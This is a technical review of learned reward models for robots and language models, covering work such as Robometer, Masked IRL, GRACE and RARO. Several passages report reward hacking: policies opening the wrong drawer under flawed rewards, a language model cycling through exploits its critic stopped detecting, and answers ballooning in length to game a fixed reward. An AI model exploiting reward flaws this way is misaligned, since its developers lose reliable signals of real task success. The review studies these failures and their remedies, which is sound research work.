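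In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) compared four ways to collect failures instead of editing successes. They guided a robot arm through mistakes by hand, recorded a policy's own attempts, filmed people failing at the task, and staged failures in a simulated copy of the scene. They fine-tuned *Robometer* (2026), a general reward model for robots, on each set and used the result to train a policy on three real tasks.

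Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Failures guided by hand gave the best result but took the most work, and the human and simulated failures were competitive. A failure therefore doesn't have to come from the robot itself to be useful. How much the failures helped is less clear, because fine-tuning also included successful demonstrations of these tasks, which may account for some of the gain.

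The original Robometer did particularly badly at stacking cups. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the model gave the scene a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved a cup. Practice with this reward lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues argue that edited videos, such as reversed ones, don't show many of the mistakes robots make, but their comparison did not include edited videos.

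One of these mistakes is performing the right action on the wrong object. *Robometer* presents examples in which predicted progress stays low when a robot smoothly carries out the wrong task. However, the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than one put in the wrong place.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how this blind spot affects a policy. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before practice, it succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after practice, in percentage points.

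| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With either learned reward, the policy got better at the task but opened the wrong drawer more often. On a physical robot, policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before this training and 10.0% after training on the true reward.

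Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The best such policy multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by the exponential of its scaled reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a policy starts with 15% successes, 15% wrong drawers and 70% failures that achieve little. If the reward is 0.8 for both successes and wrong drawers and 0.2 for the other failures, and the scaling doubles the rewards, successes and wrong drawers both rise to 29%. A failure can therefore become more common without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

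Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above an attempt on the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The usual accuracy figures don't show this weakness because most failures in the sample achieved little and were easy to reject.

RoboReward's rewritten instructions were meant to make the model sensitive to such details, and its scoring rules give the lowest score for handling the wrong object. But the language model that planned near misses was prompted not to switch to another instance of the target object, so the training data may contain few examples in which a neighboring drawer is mistaken for the target.

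Luo and colleagues found a remedy that needs no new labels or examples of failure. They redrew the images of each attempt so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its starting position. They then rescored the attempt, so opening the upper drawer no longer counted as progress. With this version of Robometer's reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as with the true reward.

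## Language models that help infer the reward (2025–2026)

Luo and colleagues made Robometer's reward less misleading by redrawing the images so that only objects named in the instruction moved. *Masked IRL*, by Minyoung Hwang and three colleagues at MIT, applies a similar restriction while training the reward. A large language model marks which parts of the state an instruction makes relevant, and the training loss penalizes the reward for depending on the rest. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a larger role, having it write the whole reward as a program and revise the program until it separates demonstrations from failures.

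### Penalizing irrelevant variables

In the MIT experiments, a robot arm carries a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it, while a person stands nearby. The instructions describe how to carry the mug, for example "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A few demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined. If the arm curves away from the laptop and the person is on the same side, the demonstrator may have wanted to avoid the laptop, the person, or both.

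GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 variables, and it returns a mask $m$ with a 1 for each relevant variable and a 0 for each irrelevant one. During training, the method adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one variable at a time and checks how much the reward changes. The masking loss adds up the changes caused by irrelevant variables:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\tau,c,m)}\left[\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)},c) - r_\theta(s,c)\,\big|\right],$$

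where $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with variable $j$ changed. The complete loss is $L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}$. The first term is the maximum-entropy loss that LC-RL uses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A constant reward would bring the masking loss to zero, but it would make the demonstrations no more probable than any other trajectory, so the first term works against it.

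In the two-door corridor, the masking loss can remove some false rewards but not others. Suppose the state lists the cells of the agent, the red door and the blue door. For "go to the red door", the mask marks the agent's and red door's cells as relevant. A reward for distance from the blue door explains the demonstration, but the loss penalizes it because moving the blue door by half a cell changes the reward by 0.5. A reward for reaching the left end of the corridor also explains the demonstration, but the loss doesn't penalize it because it depends only on the agent's cell. The learner still needs a demonstration with the doors swapped to rule it out.

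A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant variables to zero before the network receives them. This hard mask ensures that the network ignores them, but it also prevents the network from ever using a variable that the language model wrongly marks as irrelevant. With the masking loss, the network can still learn to use such a variable if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

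### Results on the handover task

For the simulated tests, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences over five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A simulated user can want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences, excluding indifference to all five. The researchers trained the reward model on 40 of these preferences, then trained it briefly on 30 others before testing it on those 30.

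They measured the win rate, which is how often the learned and true rewards rank two trajectories the same way. To reach the same win rate as the method with the masking loss, LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and hard masks needed up to 33% more. LC-RL differed only in lacking this loss, so the comparison isolates the loss's effect. Hard masks worked well when the researchers supplied correct masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew.

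The win rate measures how well a reward ranks existing trajectories, but not how an agent trained on the reward would behave. The two can differ a good deal, as they did with Robometer.

The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences, on a real arm that two experts guided by hand. They took the test trajectory that each learned reward scored highest and measured its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best available trajectory under the true reward. With GPT-4o's masks, regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with correct masks it was 59.4% lower.

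Regret comes closer to measuring behavior than the win rate does, but the reward was only used to choose from a fixed set of sensible recordings. A policy in training tries many stranger movements, and any of them might get a falsely high score. The learned reward also varied less than LC-RL's when the researchers added noise to irrelevant variables. That result is weak evidence of a better reward, since the masking loss trains the reward to be insensitive to such noise.

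### Working out what "Stay away" means

People often leave out what they think is obvious. If someone says "Stay away" while guiding the arm, the language model can't produce a useful mask from the words alone, because they don't specify whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person. The demonstration may show which one the speaker meant.

*Masked IRL* gives GPT-5 the original command, the demonstrated trajectory and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks for a clearer command that would explain the difference between the paths. The shortest path represents what a robot with no preferences would do. If the demonstrator lifts the mug high above the table while the shortest path stays low, the command likely means "Stay away from the table". When several interpretations fit, GPT-5 returns all of them, and each becomes a new training pair.

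The researchers tested this on six simple preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Each command left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included the right command in 76.4% of cases. It gave an average of 1.12 answers per case, so it wasn't just listing every possibility.

The clarified commands also led to better masks. In the table, precision is the share of variables marked relevant that really were, and recall is the share of relevant variables that the mask included.

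| Command given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

The gain came from marking fewer irrelevant variables as relevant. Recall fell slightly, although the paper's caption describes an improvement on all three measures. Even with clear commands, about a fifth of the marked variables were irrelevant, which weakens the penalty but doesn't hide any variable the reward depends on.

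On preferences not used in training, Masked IRL with clarified commands had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague ones. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers ran the clarification step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers. GPT-5's prompt also contained worked examples of the same kinds of vague command. The method needs a demonstration to clarify a command, so it can't help a robot that hears a new "Stay away" without one.

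### Writing the reward as a program

GRACE, which stands for "Generating Rewards As CodE" and comes from Apple, has no neural network in its reward. The reward is a Python program, so gradient descent can't improve it. Sapora and colleagues use evolutionary search instead, which keeps a collection of candidate programs, alters them and retains the best:

1. A language model receives some demonstrations and writes a first set of reward programs.
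2. The method scores each program on how well it separates the experts' states from negative examples, which at first come from an agent acting at random.
3. It picks programs to revise, favoring those with high scores. The language model receives each program's code, a sample of states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
4. The best programs go on to the next round, for up to 100 rounds.

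The score is the objective of AIRL's discriminator:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D_r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{negative}}\big[\log(1 - D_r)\big],$$

where $D_r$ is that discriminator with the program's reward in place of the learned function.

The method can also train an agent on the best program, add the agent's attempts to the negative examples and repeat the search. Sapora and colleagues did this in simulated walking tasks but considered it unnecessary in their tests with instructions. They chose AIRL's objective to get transferable rewards. But AIRL's guarantee applies only when the policy has learned to match the expert, so it doesn't cover a search against a random agent's behavior.

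In one of their examples, a program rewards an agent for going to a named object in BabyAI, the grid world used for the 2020 experiments on false negatives. An early version counted the task as done when the agent was next to the object, or when the object had disappeared from the grid. The later version requires the object to be in the cell directly in front of the agent. It gives a reward of 100 for success and otherwise $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest matching object.

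This partial credit isn't potential-based shaping, so in principle an agent could earn more reward by waiting beside the object than by finishing. A reader can easily check from the program that finishing earns more here, since waiting at a distance of 1 earns 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in an episode of 100 steps. A reader can also see that the program looks up the first object and color in the instruction but doesn't use the verb, so if the command were "pick up the red ball", it would reward the agent for facing the ball.

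### BabyAI with eight demonstrations

The researchers used 20 BabyAI tasks, including three new ones that couldn't have been in a language model's training data. For each task, the search used eight demonstrations and eight trajectories from a random agent. Only the final state of a demonstration counted as a success. The resulting programs ranked the experts' states above the negative ones with 100% accuracy on held-out trajectories. Accuracy fell to 81% with four demonstrations and 59% with one.

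They then trained agents for 10 million steps on these rewards, on the true reward and on GAIL's reward. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task, because with eight its success was close to zero on most tasks. These are the success rates for some of the tasks:

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tasks, one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
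| Open the door at a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Pick up the object at a given location | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row is the most relevant to instructions because in that test one program had to read each instruction and reward the right behavior. It performed nearly as well as the true reward, but the tasks were probably easier than average. Across the 20 tasks trained separately, the true reward averaged about 0.68, compared with 0.71 for GRACE and 0.47 for GAIL.

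On a few tasks, agents trained with GRACE's rewards did better than agents trained with the true reward, probably because the true reward came only on success, while many of GRACE's programs gave partial credit along the way. On the task of opening two doors, GRACE's first program was correct, but the agent got stuck. The agent learned the task after Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to make the reward rise steadily along a demonstration.

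The comparison of 8 demonstrations with 2,000 overstates the advantage of writing code. GRACE's programs read the grid as a table of exact object types and colors, while GAIL's reward model was a small vision-language model that judged images. Plain GAIL is also a weak baseline in BabyAI, as Żołna and colleagues showed by changing its negative examples. A neural reward trained on the same table, with mismatched instructions, would have been a fairer test of what the language model contributed.

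### Perfect accuracy and the wrong door

GRACE fails most clearly on the matching-door task, where the agent has to find the key and open the door of the same color. Of the three new tasks, this was the only one that agents could learn well from the true reward, so the other two are weak tests of GRACE's programs. One task is too few to show whether GRACE depends on having seen a benchmark before.

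The program's accuracy on held-out trajectories did not reveal the problem. The negative examples in that held-out set also came from a random agent, which seldom gets close to completing a task, so a program can reject them without checking every detail of the instruction. Sapora and colleagues describe other errors that fit this explanation. For the task with two doors, the programs often ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the ball-sorting task, some checked only that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, not where it had dropped them.

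They suggest correcting such errors with a suitable failed example or by treating every attempt by the learning agent as a failure. The second remedy brings back false negatives as the agent improves. An earlier version of GRACE had the language model pick out the agent's successful attempts. This carries the opposite risk, because a failure mistaken for a success would corrupt the reward.

### Setting a timer on a phone

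The researchers also tried GRACE on recordings of people using Android phones. They used 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. About 800 negative examples paired instructions for the clock with recordings from other apps, such as the calculator. These mismatches are very easy to detect, since a program could reject most of them by checking which app is open.

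The program for the timer reads the requested time from the instruction and the digits from a text description of the screen. It gives partial credit for opening the right tab and for each correct digit from the left. It assumes that a timer showing the right digits is a success even if nobody has started it, and that an instruction with no recognizable time means one minute. Whether these assumptions are mistakes depends on what the user wanted, but a developer can find them in the code and change them before training an agent.

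The training results are much less informative. Sapora and colleagues found that average success over the three clock tasks stayed between about 68% and 72%, whether the agent trained on GRACE's reward or the true one. An earlier version of the paper reports that the agent was nearly perfect on the stopwatch tasks before any training. That would put success on the timer task at roughly 10%, with neither reward raising it much. The learned reward did no visible harm, but this test can't show whether an agent could learn anything new from it.

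### Numbers and pixels

GRACE works best when the state has named parts. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the state is a list of unnamed numbers, and the resulting program rewards or penalizes "feature 0" or "feature 5" based on whether experts tend to have high or low values for them. The program is readable, but it describes the expert's states more than the robot's goal. One line is commented as giving a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but it lowers the reward in that case. The agent still scored 2,143, against 2,212 with the true reward. Readable code therefore helps only if someone checks the code itself, since the language model's comments can be wrong.

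On the humanoid, which is described by a much longer list of numbers, GRACE scored about 5,900 at best, while GAIL reached about 6,500 with 200 demonstrations. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about long arrays of numbers. Images are even harder, because an instruction such as "navigate to the cat" would require someone to write code that recognizes a cat from pixels. The researchers propose letting the program call ready-made object detectors, a return to the design Tung and colleagues used for narrated videos in 2018. Masked IRL also depends on a list of named variables, though MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* reports that the group plans to add cameras.

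*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) introduces Demo2Reward, in which a vision-language model judges from video whether a robot has carried out an instruction. The method leaves this model unchanged and uses a second model to rewrite the instruction until the first one judges a few demonstrations correctly.

Each demonstration supplies many examples, because the method cuts it off at every frame and a person labels whether the task is complete at that point. The unfinished versions serve as failures. The score for a rewritten instruction is

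$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted},$$

so avoiding false successes matters far more than recognizing every real one. For a task of moving a can, the original instruction led the model to accept all the successes but also 26.1% of the failures, often because the robot had merely picked the can up. The rewritten instruction led it to reject every failure and accept 68.8% of the successes. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that the method used for rewriting.

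With this weighting, an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, and the one just described scores only 1.007. The search therefore often gets stuck on a useless instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times and keep the best result. Some of the instructions it finds are odd. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model identifies the stick as red when it is next to the gripper.

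Agents learned much better from the rewritten instructions. On four Meta-World tasks, Demo2Reward outperformed every other vision-language reward it was compared with, and success rose by up to 40%. On some of these tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug, agents did nearly as well as with the true reward. Agents trained on RoboReward's scores solved none of the tasks. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The method could fail if the lighting or camera changed after the demonstrations, because it works from so few examples.

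### What the demonstrations still contribute

A reward inferred this way comes partly from the demonstrations and partly from what the language model already knows. In GRACE, the model has to know what a door is and why distance to a target is a useful measure of progress. In Masked IRL, it has to know that the table's height is irrelevant to staying away from a laptop. The pairs in these systems' data don't contain this information. Engineers supplied such knowledge by hand in the systems of 2015 to 2018, and they still supply some of it, for example by specifying in GPT-4o's prompt that distance from a bulky object such as a person should be measured horizontally.

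The demonstrations still had a clear effect in both methods. GRACE's accuracy rose from 59% to 100% as the number of demonstrations grew from one to eight, and only the demonstrated movement can show what a bare "Stay away" means. Neither set of experiments tested a reward that the language model produced from the instruction alone, so they don't show how much of the result comes from the language model itself.

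The language model's share of the work depends on the method. In Chen, Moorman and Gombolay's *ELEMENTAL* (2025), a vision-language model writes the reward features from a description of the task, the environment's code and pictures of a demonstration. IRL then finds the weights that best match the demonstrated behavior. The researchers divided the work this way because language models are poor at balancing features against each other. Abbeel and Ng had the same kind of difficulty with driving, where they could name the features but not the weights. ELEMENTAL's task success was 42.3% higher than that of earlier work.

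Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, let the language model influence the weights too. Their learner receives physical corrections, such as a nudge of the steering wheel, together with a remark such as "Stay far from the cones!". For each feature $i$, the model proposes a change $\mu_i$ to the weight $\theta_i$ and states how confident it is. The update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1},$$

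where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is how much the correction changed the feature. High confidence makes $\sigma_i^2$ small, so the weight moves by about $\mu_i$, as the words suggest. Low confidence makes it large, and the weight then follows the correction. $\Lambda_i$ is large for features that the model marks as irrelevant, which holds their weights nearly still. This reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using corrections alone or combining the two by simple rules. It also assumes that the model's stated confidence is reliable, because a confident misreading would override what the person did.

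Language can also help a robot get better demonstrations. The robot in Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) estimates which features its demonstrations have left unclear, explains this in words and asks for demonstrations that clarify them. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones. In the corridor, a request like this could produce the demonstration with swapped doors, which the learner needs and no mask can replace.

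None of this work shows when inferring a reward is better than copying the demonstrator. The Masked IRL experiments trained no policy, and the GRACE experiments compared it with GAIL and the true reward but not with behavioral cloning. Eight demonstrations would almost certainly be too few for cloning in BabyAI, where even simple tasks had required thousands. But GRACE's agents also practiced for 10 million steps on each task, which a physical robot could not do. Demo2Reward needed far less practice on the real arm, partly because its learner trained on the 20 demonstrations as well as on its own attempts. In its simulated tests, most agents started with a cloned policy and used the reward to improve on it.

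## Prompts paired with good answers (2024–2026)

Developers can also train a language model with a learned reward. They usually fine-tune these models on prompts paired with good answers, such as math problems with their solutions, so the data have the same form as instructions with demonstrations. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a decision process in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model adds "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is".

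Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the good answer, given the text before it. This is behavioral cloning, with the same loss used to train a robot from demonstrations. A language model can practice much more easily than a robot, though, because it can write many answers to the same prompt and the result of adding a token is always known.

### A reward inside the language model

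*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adapted IQLearn, an IRL method that needs no separate reward network. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. IQLearn treats the score of token $a$ after text $s$ as its long-run value, $Q(s,a)$. The text's value, $V(s)$, and the policy then follow from these scores as in LC-RL's planner, so $\log\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

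If $s'$ is the text after adding the token, the reward that makes this policy optimal is

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') = V(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s').$$

SFT leaves this reward partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score after a given text changes no probabilities, but it raises the reward for the next token by 5 and lowers the reward for the previous one by $5\gamma$. This is potential-based shaping again. IQLearn limits this freedom by penalizing the square of the reward:

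$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[-\log\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(V(s) + \log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss, so setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary SFT. If the model gives the expert's next token a probability of 50%, $\log\pi$ is −0.69. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is then zero only if the value falls by 0.69 when the model adds that token. The penalty therefore links the scores at each position to those at the next, up to the end of the answer, where the method sets the value to zero.

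This version uses only the experts' answers. It needs no negative examples because probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the experts' answers lowers the total probability of all others. An online version also applies the penalty to answers that the model writes during training.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested IQLearn on summarization, translation and grade-school math, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model. IQLearn did slightly better than SFT and produced more varied answers. For English-to-German translation, the IQLearn setting with the best validation score reached 34.6 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, and SFT reached 32.3. On small summarization datasets, SFT began to overfit and got worse, while IQLearn did not.

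Training on the model's own answers added variety but hardly improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't delete a wrong token. In a toy task where the agent sometimes slipped off its path, online training raised the success rate by more than 11% if the agent could step back onto the path, and by much less if it couldn't.

They also tried GAIL, which was hard to keep stable. A language model can end its answer at any point, so negative rewards can teach it to stop immediately. With positive rewards, it often wrote until it reached the length limit.

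The rewards from online IQLearn correlated somewhat with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for one measure of summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for the correctness of math answers. For SFT, the correlations were all close to zero. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) nevertheless argues that SFT already learns a reward for every token, and that researchers can recover this reward by measuring it against a suitable baseline.

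### A critic that compares two answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but collections of good answers seldom include reasoning to copy. To calculate how likely such a model is to give the expert's answer, SFT would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to that answer.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, avoid this sum by learning a reward $r_\phi(a,q)$ for answer $a$ to question $q$. If $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the gradient for the reward is

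$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

This has the same form as LC-RL's gradient, with the model's own answers in place of the planner's behavior.

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) trains one language model as both policy and critic. The critic reasons about an expert answer and one from the policy, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On the math tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy gets 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

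The tie option matters as the policy approaches the expert's level. A critic that can't tell the answers apart earns 0.5 on average by guessing, and would do better to declare a tie. Guessing is the better choice only when the critic is more than 55% sure. In an earlier design, the critic judged one answer at a time. As the policy improved, that critic's verdicts became nearly random, and the policy's rewards became very noisy.

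Half of the comparisons used to train the critic contain the policy's latest answers, and the other half contain answers from a store of all its earlier ones. Without this store, the policy cycled through old exploits that the critic no longer detected.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general math problems. For poetry, the score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human original. The last column gives results for an oracle, which uses reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answer. All figures are percentages.

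| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

RARO beat SFT on every task, but in these results it could use up to 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, it solved only 33.1% of the Countdown problems, fewer than SFT. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from learning to reason, although the demonstrations contained no reasoning. In Countdown, for example, the model learned to try a combination, check whether the result was too high or too low, and try another.

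For the smaller model, the gain over SFT was larger on Countdown than on DeepMath. This fits the argument that a learned reward helps most when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A critic can check a Countdown answer with a little arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem.

### Where fine-tuning still wins

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) returned to judging one answer at a time. Its method, RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), trains a separate judge to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and uses this probability as the reward. The judge's negative examples are the model's current answers, without the reasoning behind them. After a warm-up period, RAL skips most of the judge's updates whenever the judge is too accurate, so that the model can keep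 up.

The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks, using the best judge for each.

| Task | SFT | RAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown, with the answer written as code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Work out a molecule's formula from its structure | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

RAL trained for longer than the oracle, so these results don't show that it learns as efficiently. How RAL compares with SFT depends heavily on the task. SFT trains the model to give the product of two large numbers without working it out, and the model almost never got it right. But SFT did best on molecular formulas, where Bou and colleagues suggest that reasoning may matter less. SFT is still the simpler choice when a model can learn to produce the answer directly.

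Larger judges gave better results, with accuracy on the Countdown task rising from 71.8% with a small judge to 87.8% with a larger one. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a discriminator that started as a copy of the model it was training. When the discriminator's output was the only reward, the model learned to fix bugs with small edits, as people do, but did not fix more bugs. The discriminator's reward also did little to improve accuracy on a version of Countdown. Judge size may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, though the teams also used different models and demonstrations.

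Damani and colleagues multiplied the discriminator's output by the result of a correctness test, which raised accuracy on bug fixing from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed small. They conclude that demonstrations show style more directly than correctness.

A learned reward can also improve a model after SFT. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

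| Demonstrations | SFT | Learned reward alone | SFT, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| 500 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |

The learned reward alone beat SFT only with the smaller dataset, much as learned rewards in BabyAI had their largest advantage when demonstrations were scarce. The learned reward that was compared with SFT also used another language model's scores for the helpfulness and harmlessness of each answer.

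### Correct answers labeled as failures

False negatives also occur in this setting, because the judge is trained to treat all the model's answers as failures, including the correct ones. They do little harm when a question has only one correct answer. Suppose the model multiplies two numbers correctly 90% of the time. An ideal judge gives the correct product a score of 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53 and any wrong product a score of zero. AGILE would give no reward if the score fell to 0.5, but RAL has no cutoff. Its learning algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above average, so it still favors the correct product.

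Bou and colleagues observed that as the model became better at multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell toward 50%, but answers with smaller errors still tended to score higher.

Questions with several correct answers are harder because, as with AGILE, the judge gives a lower score to a correct answer that appears more often in the model's output than in the references. On Countdown, the judge could still distinguish the model's answers from the references late in training, and Bou and colleagues think the variety of correct answers may be part of the reason. The model's accuracy still kept rising, presumably because wrong answers scored even lower.

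RARO's critic also earns its full reward for picking the expert's answer when both answers are correct, although it can declare a tie. Late in training on DeepMath, it declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem because their discriminator's negative examples need to include only answers that pass the correctness test, so it learns to judge style. Wrong answers earn nothing, whatever their style.

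### Using the reward again

The usual argument for learning a reward is that it can be reused, and *rePIRL* (2026) extends this argument to language models. If neither the expert nor the trained model handles some type of question well, developers could combine the learned reward with a new one for those questions and continue training.

Most of these experiments did not test whether a learned reward works on a new model or task. Bou and colleagues note that developers can discard the judge after training. Cai and colleagues reused their critic to choose the best of 16 answers, which raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from about 58% to 68%, but they used the same model and task as in training. They also report that the critic's preferences can change greatly between training steps, which makes it a doubtful reward for a new model. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations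 with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one learned reward to train a model, rank answers and locate errors in reasoning, and it also tests transfer. But this method learns from the experts' reasoning, which most collections of answers lack.

Wiliński and colleagues used a reward that depends on eight features of an answer, including its length. When they kept this reward fixed while training the SFT model on it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. These long answers scored higher on the reward than the experts' answers, but the other language model preferred them to the original model's answers only 58.1% of the time, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone. Regularly refitting the reward to the model's latest answers prevented this.

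When length was left out of the features, the fixed reward did almost as well as the refitted one (83.7% against 84.6%). A fixed reward can therefore train a language model if it offers no easy shortcut. Because the reward was a simple formula with named features, the researchers could trace the shortcut to the weight on length. They also tried the method on another model and another dataset, but they fitted a new reward each time, so those results show that the procedure transfers but not that a fitted reward does.
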